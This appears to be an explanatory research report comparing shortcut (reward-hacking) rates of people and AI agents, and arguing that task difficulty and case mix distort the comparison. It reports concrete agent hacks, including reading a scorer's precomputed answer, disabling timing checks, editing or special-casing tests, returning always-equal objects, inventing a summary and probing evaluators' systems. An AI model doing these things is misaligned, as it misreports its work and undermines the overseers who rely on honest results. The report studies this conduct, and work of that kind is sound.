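# Comparing shortcut rates of people and AI agents on tasks of matched difficulty

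## Shortcut rates, and why people and agents face different tasks

AI agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a spreadsheet. Agents sometimes take shortcuts, meaning that they make a task count as done without doing what it asked for. People do this at work too, but simply comparing how often each group does it can mislead, because the two groups do different work. Evaluators tend to give agents tasks at or beyond the limit of what the agents can do, whereas employers tend to give people tasks they can finish. If people and agents both take more shortcuts when they can't complete a task honestly, part of any difference between their shortcut rates comes from the tasks they were given.

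### The basic terms

A *shortcut* is an action that gets a task counted as done in a way that the task's rules or evident purpose exclude. When an AI system takes a shortcut, researchers often call it reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a coding example. The task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and a scoring script compared the program's output with a known correct answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote code that traced back into the running script, found the answer the script had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step the script needed to measure the real running time.

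Suppose a manager asks an analyst to find the five-year growth rates of forty companies in a financial database. Developers now train agents on nearly the same task, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the firms that build training tasks for them. The honest approach is to look up each company. One shortcut is to copy the figures from a checker's answer file. Another, which both the analyst and the agent could take, is to fill the last ten rows with plausible guesses and hand in the sheet as finished.

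The definition above does not depend on what the worker was thinking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes the same approach in its 2025 account of cheating on AI evaluations. For measurement, it considers whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not whether the model broke a written rule or should have known better. Nobody therefore has to settle what a model understood before comparing it with a person. Some cases are still borderline. In many runs of one METR task, the agent tried to read contest answers that it wrongly assumed were on the machine. METR counted these runs as reward hacking, with some hesitation. A strict reading of the definition would exclude them, because trying to read answers that do not exist cannot make a task count as done. Either convention seems defensible if evaluators also apply it to human workers.

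A worker's *overall shortcut rate* is the share of all assigned tasks on which the worker takes a shortcut. *Honest ability*, written p, is the probability that a given worker solves a given task within its limits when no shortcut is available. The limits include time and tools, so a courier who needs ten hours to deliver every parcel but has only eight has a low p for that round, even if he is a good driver.

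So p depends on both the worker and the task, and *relative difficulty* means how hard a task is for a particular worker, not how hard it is in general. The two can differ greatly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on a set of puzzle games without instructions, reports that human testers could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Relative difficulty also changes over time. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard test set-up, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

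Each worker has two *conditional shortcut rates*, one for the tasks the worker could have solved honestly and one for the tasks it could not. The *case mix* of a group of workers is the distribution of relative difficulty among the tasks they get.

In METR's data, an overall shortcut rate can vary greatly with the choice of tasks. An early version of o3 took shortcuts in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a suite of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often (about 30% or above) on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks. METR suggests that the gap may be due to greater difficulty, to the model being able to see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, or to differences in the software around the model, so it can't be attributed to difficulty alone. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one comparable case among them. It adds that people had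 more obvious ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which it did see on rare occasions.

### How agents end up at their limit

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used mainly to tell models apart. An item that every leading model solves no longer helps with this. Easy items stop being useful first, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes, and the benchmark becomes less informative as it ages. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models score so close together, near the highest score yet reached, that evaluation noise could explain the differences. Of the 60 text benchmarks they studied, 29 showed high or very high saturation. They advise builders to set criteria for revising or retiring a benchmark when they design it.

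Builders have responded by making new benchmarks very hard. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at launch. It also cites a stricter rule from Ofir Press, a co-creator of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, that questions should be so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero. Some builders use models to filter questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 academic questions, the organisers tried each proposed question on several frontier models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

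A set chosen this way is somewhat easier than its launch score suggests. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 imagines a builder who runs a model on a pool of items, keeps the 30% it got wrong, and launches the benchmark with that model's score at 0%. If the failures were independent and due to chance, a new model of the same strength would score 70% on the remaining items. Real failures are not independent, as shash42 acknowledges, and many of the remaining items will be truly hard. But measuring a conditional shortcut rate requires tasks on which a model's p is low, and these are not the same set as the tasks it failed once.

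When models catch up, developers move to harder tasks. As models neared the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python repair tasks, developers replaced it with SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several languages. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* records the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) making that switch on its dashboard. The pass rate of frontier models on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old recipe for reasoning tests as obsolete. That recipe was text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do in several hours. One replacement it proposes is open mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, on which p may be close to zero for every worker.

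Developers face pressure to use hard tasks, but not every test is at the limit of what models can do. Akhtar and Reuel's sample consists of benchmarks that developers still use, and nearly half were saturated, so developers evidently still run models on many tasks that those models can do. (This isn't true of all 29 saturated benchmarks, since a benchmark can also score high on the saturation index when the top models have similarly low scores.) An agent's overall shortcut rate on SWE-bench Pro would probably have differed between the start and end of those eight months, even if the agent behaved the same way on tasks of a given relative difficulty.

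Training also selects for difficulty. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward for the group of attempts at the same task, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. If all the attempts fail, or all pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

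*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe that builds on GRPO, therefore draws more tasks than it needs and discards those with a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) attributes the largest part of DAPO's accuracy gain over GRPO to this step. Later recipes filter tasks differently. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) drops such problems after each pass through the data but lets the hard ones back in with a probability of 10%, in case the model has learned enough to solve them. *ReNCE* (2026) favors hard tasks more strongly, using only those on which at least half the attempts fail and permanently removing any with a pass rate above 80%. In Barber and Denain's interviews, several people wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 tries, and a task might leave the pool at around 70%.

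Such a filter only partly protects agents from the *impossible task*, one that no worker can complete within the rules. It should remove tasks with a pass rate of zero, but the pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader accepts, which is not p. Suppose no attempt can solve a task honestly, but one in thirty gets past the grader by a trick. The pass rate is then about 3%, so the task stays in the pool and training rewards the trick. A founder of one firm that builds such tasks told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero might be infeasible unless another person had solved it blind. A task at 3% might also be infeasible if nobody has checked how the successful attempts passed.

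Other tasks are impossible by accident. A *defective task* has a wrong checker or reference answer, so it can reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which made those tasks extremely hard or impossible for any model or person. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not in the task description, so a correct repair fails unless its writer happens to pick that name. The 59.4% applies only to this subset, which was chosen for its difficulty. It amounts to at least about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

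SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor, has more broken tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of it. Some broken tasks can still be passed, because their tests check too little and accept incomplete work. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 9.4% in the engineers'. Excluding these tasks leaves roughly 23% to 25% of the benchmark with tests that are too strict or instructions that omit or misstate what the tests require.

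That remainder is larger than the 19.7% of tasks that a model with an 80.3% pass rate fails, so the model must be passing some tasks that look almost impossible. It may guess the unstated requirement, or it may already know the answer. On the older benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes from a later version of the software. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an analysis by the coding company Cursor in which an auditing model judged that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. A published pass rate can therefore overstate honest ability by a good deal.

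### Why people mostly get work they can finish

Several things usually raise p before a task reaches an employee. Employers hire for that sort of work, often on evidence that the applicant has done it before, and train people before giving them responsibility. A sensible manager gives awkward cases to colleagues who have handled similar ones and routine cases to newcomers. People who keep failing at a job tend to leave it, and others who would have failed never apply. These are general observations rather than measurements, and they surely hold better in some firms than in others.

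*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from online freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The recruited freelancers had on average 2,341 hours of paid work on the platform and 89 earlier jobs, and they specialised in the categories they were hired for. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. Professionals had completed all 240 projects, while the best agent tested in October 2025 produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Honest ability on the same projects was therefore high for the people who originally did them but close to zero on nearly all of them for the agents of that date.

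The sample overstates how often people can complete these tasks. Mazeika and colleagues bought finished work, which excluded projects that a freelancer turned down, abandoned or botched. SWE-bench is biased in the same way, since each of its tasks comes from a software issue that a programmer had already resolved. Also, p concerns whether the person assigned a task could do it, which is a much stronger claim than that someone has done it.

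Turning human work into a test can make a feasible task infeasible. Open-source programmers settle what a change should do through long exchanges with the software's maintainers. OpenAI attributes many of the defects in SWE-bench Pro to final code and tests that reflect agreements missing from the problem description. Unlike the programmer who wrote `get_annotation`, an agent that gets only the description has to guess that name, and it usually has nobody to ask.

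Many people do face tasks they can't complete. Mathematicians mostly fail to solve the open problems they work on, and research scientists run many experiments that yield nothing useful. Sales staff may have quotas they can't meet honestly in a bad year. Teachers answer for exam results that depend on much besides teaching, detectives have cases without usable evidence, and couriers and warehouse workers can get schedules that leave too little time. The mix of tasks in these jobs may be more like an agent's than an accountant's.

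Agents also take shortcuts in ordinary use, where no benchmark builder has picked tasks to defeat them. The research group Transluce studied real coding sessions, looking for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. According to Rogero's summary, it found both behaviours at high rates and rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. These behaviours only partly overlap with shortcuts, and users also give agents tasks that are too hard, so the 2% does not measure how often agents take shortcuts on feasible tasks.

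### A worked example

Suppose a person and an agent behave in exactly the same way. Each takes a shortcut on 2% of the tasks it can solve honestly and on 30% of those it cannot. The person can solve 95% of assigned tasks and the agent 40%. All of these figures are inventions, and they simplify by sorting tasks into solvable and unsolvable where p would vary by degrees. Write s for the share of tasks the worker can solve, a for its shortcut rate on those tasks and b for its rate on the rest. The overall rate is then

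overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

For 1,000 tasks each, this gives:

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the worker can solve | 950 | 400 |
| Shortcuts on those tasks (2%) | 19 | 8 |
| Tasks the worker cannot solve | 50 | 600 |
| Shortcuts on those tasks (30%) | 15 | 180 |
| All shortcuts | 34 | 188 |
| Overall shortcut rate | 3.4% | 18.8% |

The agent's overall shortcut rate is five and a half times the person's, although both take shortcuts at the same rate on tasks they can solve and at the same rate on tasks they can't. If each had the other's mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks, their overall rates would swap. The gap of 15.4 percentage points is the difference in solvable share (0.95 − 0.40) multiplied by the difference in shortcut rate between unsolvable and solvable tasks (0.30 − 0.02), so it would disappear if either difference were zero. Whether inability affects real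 agents this much is an empirical question; Rogero says only that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

Case mix can hide a difference as well as create one. For example, another agent might also be able to solve 40% of its tasks, but take shortcuts on only 1% of those and 5% of the rest. Its overall rate would be 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%, the same as the person's in the previous example. Judged by overall rates alone, the two would seem equally honest, even though on tasks they can't solve, the agent takes shortcuts one-sixth as often as the person.

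## How agents' shortcut rates change when honest success is out of reach

The 2% and 30% rates in the worked example are invented, and how much case mix matters depends on how far apart the real rates are. METR's data isn't enough to determine that gap, because its two task suites differ in more than difficulty. A cleaner test keeps the shortcut the same and makes only the honest work harder. Two studies from 2026 did this, and several others gave agents tasks that nobody could complete within the rules.

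### Making the honest work harder

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had agents play simple text games with access to a small set of files. The files offered two shortcuts. One file contained the answer, and the game's source code, which the agent could read, contained a bug. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the bug completed any shorter guess with letters from the secret word. In Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, it let a larger disk sit on a smaller one. Because the researchers had planted both shortcuts, a program could detect when an agent used one, without anyone having to judge the agent's intent.

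Each game had five levels of difficulty. Wordle went from six guesses down to two, Tower of Hanoi from three disks to seven, and the 15-Puzzle, a sliding-tile game, from five random shuffling moves to fifty. Five models played each game ten times at each level, for 750 runs in all. For most models and games, the share of runs with a shortcut rose steadily with difficulty. In one Wordle run with two guesses, the model read the source code, noticed a bug, wrote that it would exploit it, then found the answer file and entered the word. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the system files after writing that deduction seemed unlikely to work with one guess left.

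Each combination had only ten games, and three shortcuts in ten games are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the evidence comes from the pattern across many combinations. Extra disks also make a game longer (at least 7 moves with three disks, but 127 with seven), which gives the agent more chances to look around. That can't explain the result for Wordle, where the harder games are shorter. The program also recorded a shortcut whenever an agent read the answer file, whether or not the agent used it, and the game rules did not forbid opening files. Roth and colleagues accept that some agents may have read the file out of curiosity, though curiosity alone would not explain why the rate rose with difficulty.

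Raising the stakes affected shortcut rates much less than making the games harder did. In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues told some models that they would be replaced if they lost. This made little difference overall, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took fewer shortcuts under the more threatening prompts.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, used longer tasks that resemble office work, such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up a program. Each step has a standard and a hard version. The hard version requires two to ten times as much honest work, with larger files, decoys, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks, but it offers the same shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. The shortcut rate rose for all 13 models, of which these are five:

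| Model | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

An increase from zero to 1.8% could be due to chance in a sample of this size, but chance would rarely produce an increase in all 13 models. Thaman interprets the results as evidence of a threshold, where training holds shortcuts back only while the honest solution remains manageable. Testing two levels of difficulty can show that the rate rises, but not that there is a threshold or where it lies.

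Both studies varied difficulty without measuring p at each level, so the increase in shortcuts may be due to effort as well as inability. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to extract certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. o3 instead copied the numbers from one of the grader's files in two calls. When Thaman removed the directory containing that file, o3 solved the task honestly, so it had evidently been able to do so all along. The same seems to be true of many other shortcuts in the benchmark, because tightening the environment cut the average shortcut rate from 6.5% to 0.8% but lowered the success rate only from 83.2% to 82.8%.

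If the amount of honest work affects shortcut rates independently of p, two tasks with the same p can produce different rates, and matching workers on p will not remove the whole effect of case mix. Shortcut rates also depend on how much effort the shortcut takes. When Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle answer deeper among the files, the shortcut rate fell. Two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the answer file in every game when the prompt included its location, and in none when they had to look for it.

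Thaman also linked tasks into chains, in which each task depends on the output of the one before. Shortcut rates were low for chains of one or two tasks and rose sharply at five. Longer chains have more steps at which a shortcut can occur, but a constant rate per step would produce a smooth rise. At 2% per step, for example, the rate would be about 4% for two steps and 10% for five. Thaman attributes the jump to the grading of the fifth step, which is the first that the grader checks in a way the agent can't reproduce. An agent that can't tell whether its honest work is good enough may then behave much like one that can't do the work.

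Difficulty also seems to matter during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models trained on easier problems began taking shortcuts about 70 training steps later, on average.

### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided having to estimate p in *ImpossibleBench* by making it zero. They took coding tasks from existing benchmarks and had a model alter the tests to contradict the task description. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, for example from 4 to 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. They told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an honest solution always fails and every pass is a shortcut. The pass rate is therefore b in the worked example's formula, the shortcut rate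 given that the worker cannot solve the task.

For the tasks based on SWE-bench, where the agent repairs a whole software repository, Zhong and colleagues checked that the alterations worked. They ran the altered tests on the original correct repair and on an empty one, and discarded any alteration whose tests either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run this check on the tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, because it lacks standard solutions.

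GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems. The models sometimes edited the tests despite the instructions, and sometimes wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the expected result. In a more elaborate version, the program returned an object defined as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeded.

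Since p is zero in all three sets, inability can't explain why one of GPT-5's rates is 26 times another. The repository tasks came with many files and more tools, which may have made shortcuts easier to find or carry out. Changing only the wording of the instructions also cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting programming problems from 92% to 1%.

When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed, the average shortcut rate on the conflicting repository tasks rose only from 33% to 38%. Most of these shortcuts therefore do not depend on a series of rejected submissions.

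A pass rate also leaves out agents that try a shortcut and fail, so it partly measures skill at taking shortcuts. This may explain a result that seems to contradict the effect of difficulty. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) independently built a similar evaluation by putting one wrong test into each of 80 easy and 80 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The easy set had one of the highest average shortcut rates of their eight settings. On an easy problem, an agent can write a correct program and add an exception for the wrong test. On a hard one, it must also get past all the correct tests for the shortcut to count. Agents could therefore be equally willing to take shortcuts on both sets, or even more willing on the hard one.

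Another of the settings with the highest shortcut rates was a non-coding task in which an agent had to record sales on the last day of the quarter. There were too few valid sales to meet its quota, but it could meet the quota by logging invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale. In a data-entry setting, one of several task files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

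### Hard tasks and defective tasks

An agent has a reason to disregard an altered test, because the test is wrong, but it has no such reason when the tests are correct and the problem is hard, even if its chance of passing honestly is no better. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) allows the two cases to be compared. It tested coding agents on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and let them read and edit the test files. Nine of the problems, which the paper calls ambiguous, turned out to be defective by accident. For example, one asks for any pair of numbers that meets a condition, but for one input the tests accept only the pair 20250126 and 1.

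The percentages in their results correspond to the following counts for two of the agents. "Hard-coded" means the agent wrote in the expected answers or read them from the test file. A "heuristic" is a partial method, such as trying every possibility for small inputs and always printing 0 for large ones.

| | Codex, sound problems | Codex, ambiguous problems | Claude Code, sound problems | Claude Code, ambiguous problems |
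|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved honestly | 112 | 2 | 61 | 1 |
| Failed honestly | 31 | 2 | 51 | 3 |
| Hard-coded | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Heuristic | 1 | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 145 | 9 | 145 | 9 |

Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded 1 of the 33 sound problems it did not solve honestly, and 4 of the 7 ambiguous ones. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded 3 of 84 and 3 of 8. When these agents could not solve a sound problem, they usually submitted a solution that failed.

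Nine ambiguous problems are too few for a precise rate, and failing once doesn't prove that p was low, but the contrast is large for both agents. Researchers who group hard and defective tasks together as unsolvable could greatly overstate how often agents take shortcuts on the hard ones. Hard-coding an answer is also easier to excuse when the tests would reject a correct solution, and Gabor and colleagues consider the right behavior in that case debatable.

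Claude Code's 30 heuristics are harder to classify. If they count as shortcuts, its rate on the sound problems it did not solve rises from 4% to 39%. But 24 of the 30 failed tests that the agent could see, so they did not get the task counted as done, and those 24 are not shortcuts by the definition given earlier. They look more like partial answers from someone who has run out of ideas. Whether the agent is being honest in such cases depends on whether it admits that the answer is partial.

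Gabor and colleagues found that newer Anthropic reasoning models took fewer shortcuts on these problems than older ones. They warn that this may not be an improvement in behaviour, because newer models also solve more of a fixed set of problems, and the shortcuts may only have moved to harder tasks. Under the formula, with the invented shortcut rates of 2% on problems an agent can solve and 30% on problems it can't, an agent's overall rate falls from 18.8% to 7.6% when it improves from solving 40% of a benchmark to solving 80%, even though neither of those two rates has changed.

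### A signal that a task is going badly

If failure leads to shortcuts, a trace of the failure may appear inside the model before it takes one. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace in three models whose internal workings can be inspected. They had each model write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, some going well and some going badly. The stories contained no cheating and did not say outright how the task was going. The researchers then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and subtracted the average for the good stories from the average for the bad ones. They call the resulting direction in the space of activations "task badness" and use the strength of the activations along it as a signal.

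As a check, the models received a message saying that a repair had failed its tests for the Nth time and that the tests had taken M seconds. The signal rose with N, levelling off at around ten failures, but did not rise in the same way with M.

The clearest results come from Qwen3.6-27B on a conflicting task from Zhong and colleagues. Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test, the signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. After the edit it fell to 0.8%, close to its level on a solvable version of the task. In honest runs, the signal rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the matching period. The rise predicts cheating moderately well. In a random pair of one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run has the larger rise 77% of the time. No fixed level of the signal marks the point at which Qwen cheats, since 73% of the honest runs also reached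 the typical level of a cheating run.

To test whether the signal helps cause cheating, the researchers subtracted the direction from Qwen's activations while it worked. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount cut the cheating rate from 97% of runs to 39%. Qwen still wrote that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept submitting honest repairs for longer. On a second task, adding the direction raised the rate from 41% to 87%. Subtracting a large amount eliminated cheating on the first task, but this was because the model often reported that failing tests had passed.

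Other directions had smaller effects on the first task. The cheating rate was still 80% after subtracting the direction for an impossible task, and 77% after subtracting the one for hard work that is making progress. This suggests that Qwen's cheating depends more on the work going badly than on the task being hard or impossible. If so, p is only a rough guide to cheating, because an agent can do badly for a while on a task it could finish, or abandon an impossible one before many failures build up. However, the doses were about ten times as large as the signal's natural rise before cheating, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues accept that the signal probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without intervention.

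The results for GPT-OSS-20B are weaker. This model worked on programming problems that could be solved honestly, but it could also call a forbidden function that returned the answer. The badness signal was higher in cheating runs than in runs that solved the problem, but it was just as high in runs that failed honestly, so it did not distinguish failing runs that led to cheating from those that did not. Subtracting the signal's direction cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two randomly chosen directions cut it further, to 1 run in 146. That random direction also tripled the length of the model's output and raised its honest success rate to 60%. The experiment therefore does not show that the badness signal causes cheating in GPT-OSS, but it fits the simpler idea that agents cheat less when they can solve the problem.

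Gemma-4-31B gave mixed results. On one impossible coding task, subtracting the direction cut cheating from 42% to 20%, while random directions had no significant effect. A second test used office work from *CheatBench* (2026), which has ten categories of tasks designed to show whether agents cheat when a task becomes difficult. Gemma had to write a report for a client, and a reviewer rejected every version and revealed where a competitor's report was stored. In most of the runs where Gemma cheated, it opened the competitor's report after at most one rejection, and changing the signal had no clear effect. The instructions did not plainly forbid using the report, so Gemma may not have treated it as cheating. On the programming problems with the forbidden function, Gemma solved all 38 of the hardest ones tried and never used the function.

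### Evidence that does not fit

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking exercises that require finding a hidden string of characters without going beyond the permitted systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it analysed attempted to cheat in some runs, and that the rate showed no clear trend as capability increased. These rates are lower bounds because AISI's automated monitor may miss some attempts.

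More capable models can solve more of the exercises, so they may take fewer shortcuts out of inability, but they may also be better at finding shortcuts when they get stuck. On their impossible repository tasks, Zhong and colleagues generally found higher shortcut rates among more capable models, although newer Claude models had lower rates than Claude Sonnet 3.7. When some tasks are solvable, solving more of them can offset a higher shortcut rate on the rest. Suppose one agent can solve 40% of its tasks and takes shortcuts on 2% of those and 20% of the rest. A more capable agent can solve 70% and takes shortcuts on 2% of those and 38% of the rest. Both have an overall shortcut rate of 12.8%.

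A flat trend is therefore weak evidence about how a given agent behaves when it can't solve a task. But it is a reason not to predict one model's shortcut rate from another's using capability alone. AISI thinks the details of each model's training, including training meant to make it behave well, substantially affect its shortcut rate.

In its most striking example, a configuration error had made one exercise unsolvable. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. This is a single case, without a figure for how often models do this on impossible exercises compared with feasible ones.

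In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build models that predict a number or a label from a table of data, and to score as high as possible on a public test set. Two of the three tasks contained a real pattern that an honest method could find. In one of these, the public test set included the same people or devices as the training data, so the agent could look up their typical values instead of predicting them. In the other, it contained near-copies of training rows. In the third task, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could do better than 50% except by luck.

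The judges, also language models, found shortcuts in 82.5% and 72.5% of runs on the first two tasks, where honest work was possible, but in only 16.3% on the third. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what the inability account predicts.

The 16.3% depends heavily on what the judges counted. Agents on the coin-flip task often read the test labels and used them to choose between candidate models, although the instructions allowed them to use the labels only through the official scoring program. Prasad and colleagues told the judges that reading the labels was not in itself a shortcut if the final submission did not contain the leaked information and scored close to chance on fresh data. Since the labels were coin flips, any submission would score close to chance on fresh data, so almost every run met the second condition. The two judges also disagreed more on this task than on the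 others. One found shortcuts in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. Counting every run in which an agent broke the rule about labels would probably give a much higher rate.

The high rates on the other two tasks do not depend on this exemption, and they show that agents take many shortcuts when honest work is possible. It is less clear whether honest success was possible, because the tasks had no pass mark. An agent could always hand in a fair model, but no fair model could match the score available from looking up the answers. So p may be high if success means a sound prediction, but it is close to zero if success means the best public score, which the agents were instructed to aim for. Researchers comparing people and agents on open-ended tasks like these have to set a required score before they can say who was able to reach it.

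The same study also provides some evidence that difficulty affects the shortcut rate. Across the three tasks combined, the rate was 70.7% with 100 rows of data, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a real pattern is easier to find in a larger table. The rate did not fall this way on the first task, where looking up the answers remained the easiest way to get a high score.

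### How far inability predicts shortcuts

A single agent in a fixed environment usually takes more shortcuts when the honest work is harder. The evidence is fairly good, because Roth and colleagues and Thaman both kept the available shortcuts the same and found the increase in most or all of their models. Inability predicts shortcuts poorly across environments, where GPT-5's shortcut rate on impossible tasks ranged from 1% to 76% even under strict instructions. Inability is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a shortcut, since o3 copied answers it could have worked out and Codex usually failed honestly on sound problems it did not solve.

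The size of the gap this could explain between people and agents depends on the agent and the kind of task. In the worked example, the gap was 0.55 (the difference in solvable share) times the difference between the shortcut rates on solvable and unsolvable tasks. Thaman's standard and hard versions can stand in for solvable and unsolvable tasks, although this probably understates the difference in rates, since agents can still solve some of the hard ones. The gap would then be about 1 percentage point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 points for o3. It would be 24 points with the hard-coding rates that Gabor and colleagues found for Codex on sound and ambiguous problems, but that figure is mainly about defective tasks and is based on only nine of them.

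## What people do when they cannot meet the target honestly

Comparing these agents with people requires a conditional shortcut rate for people, which is how often they take a shortcut when they cannot do a task honestly. This rate is harder to measure for people than for agents, because nobody can run one person through the same task fifty times from a fresh start. A researcher has to observe what someone was able to do and what that person then claimed, without seeming to watch. Two laboratory studies came fairly close to this. Investigators have also examined workplaces where employees had targets they could not meet, but their counts are much rougher.

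### A word game with a goal most people miss

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 undergraduates seven rounds of a word game. In each round, the students had one minute to make as many English words as they could from a new set of seven letters. The researchers told 57 students just to do their best, gave 44 a goal of nine words per round, and gave 53 the same goal plus $2 for each round they reached it in. Nine words was the 90th percentile in a pilot study, so most students would miss the goal in most rounds.

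Afterwards the students marked their own work with a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made nine valid words. The experimenters left the room, and students with the paid goal took their own earnings from an envelope of cash. A false tick, which counts as a shortcut here, seemed untraceable because workbooks and answer sheets went into separate sealed boxes. But a final round used a different set of letters for each student, so the researchers could match each workbook to its answer sheet.

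The averages and percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| | Do your best | Goal, no pay | Goal and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds missed | 351 | 268 | 281 |
| Falsely claimed | 9 (2.6%) | 14 (5.2%) | 36 (12.8%) |
| Rounds missed by one word | 27 | 29 | 33 |
| Falsely claimed | 4 (15%) | 10 (34%) | 16 (48%) |
| Rounds missed by two or more words | 324 | 239 | 248 |
| Falsely claimed | 5 (1.5%) | 4 (1.7%) | 20 (8.1%) |

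Students with a paid goal falsely claimed to have met it in about one in eight of the rounds they missed, and in nearly half of those they missed by a single word. Both goal groups, paid and unpaid, overstated their results significantly more than the group told to do its best. The difference between the two goal groups could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence for the effect of having a goal than for the effect of money. *Motivated to disengage*, a later study of goal commitment, similarly argues that the prospect of a reward does not fully explain why people cheat to reach goals.

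Some of the false claims were probably mistakes. A student who writes nine words without noticing that one is invalid will overstate the round by accident, most likely when the other eight are valid. The do-your-best group had no goal to lie about and still claimed nine words in 15% of the rounds with eight valid ones. Schweitzer and colleagues tested for carelessness by counting how often students made nine words and claimed fewer. In both goal groups, this was less common than overstatement as a share of the rounds where each error was possible. But that test can't detect an unnoticed invalid word, which only pushes claims upwards. The do-your-best group is a better check, and subtracting its 15% still leaves about 20 percentage points for the unpaid goal and 34 for the paid one.

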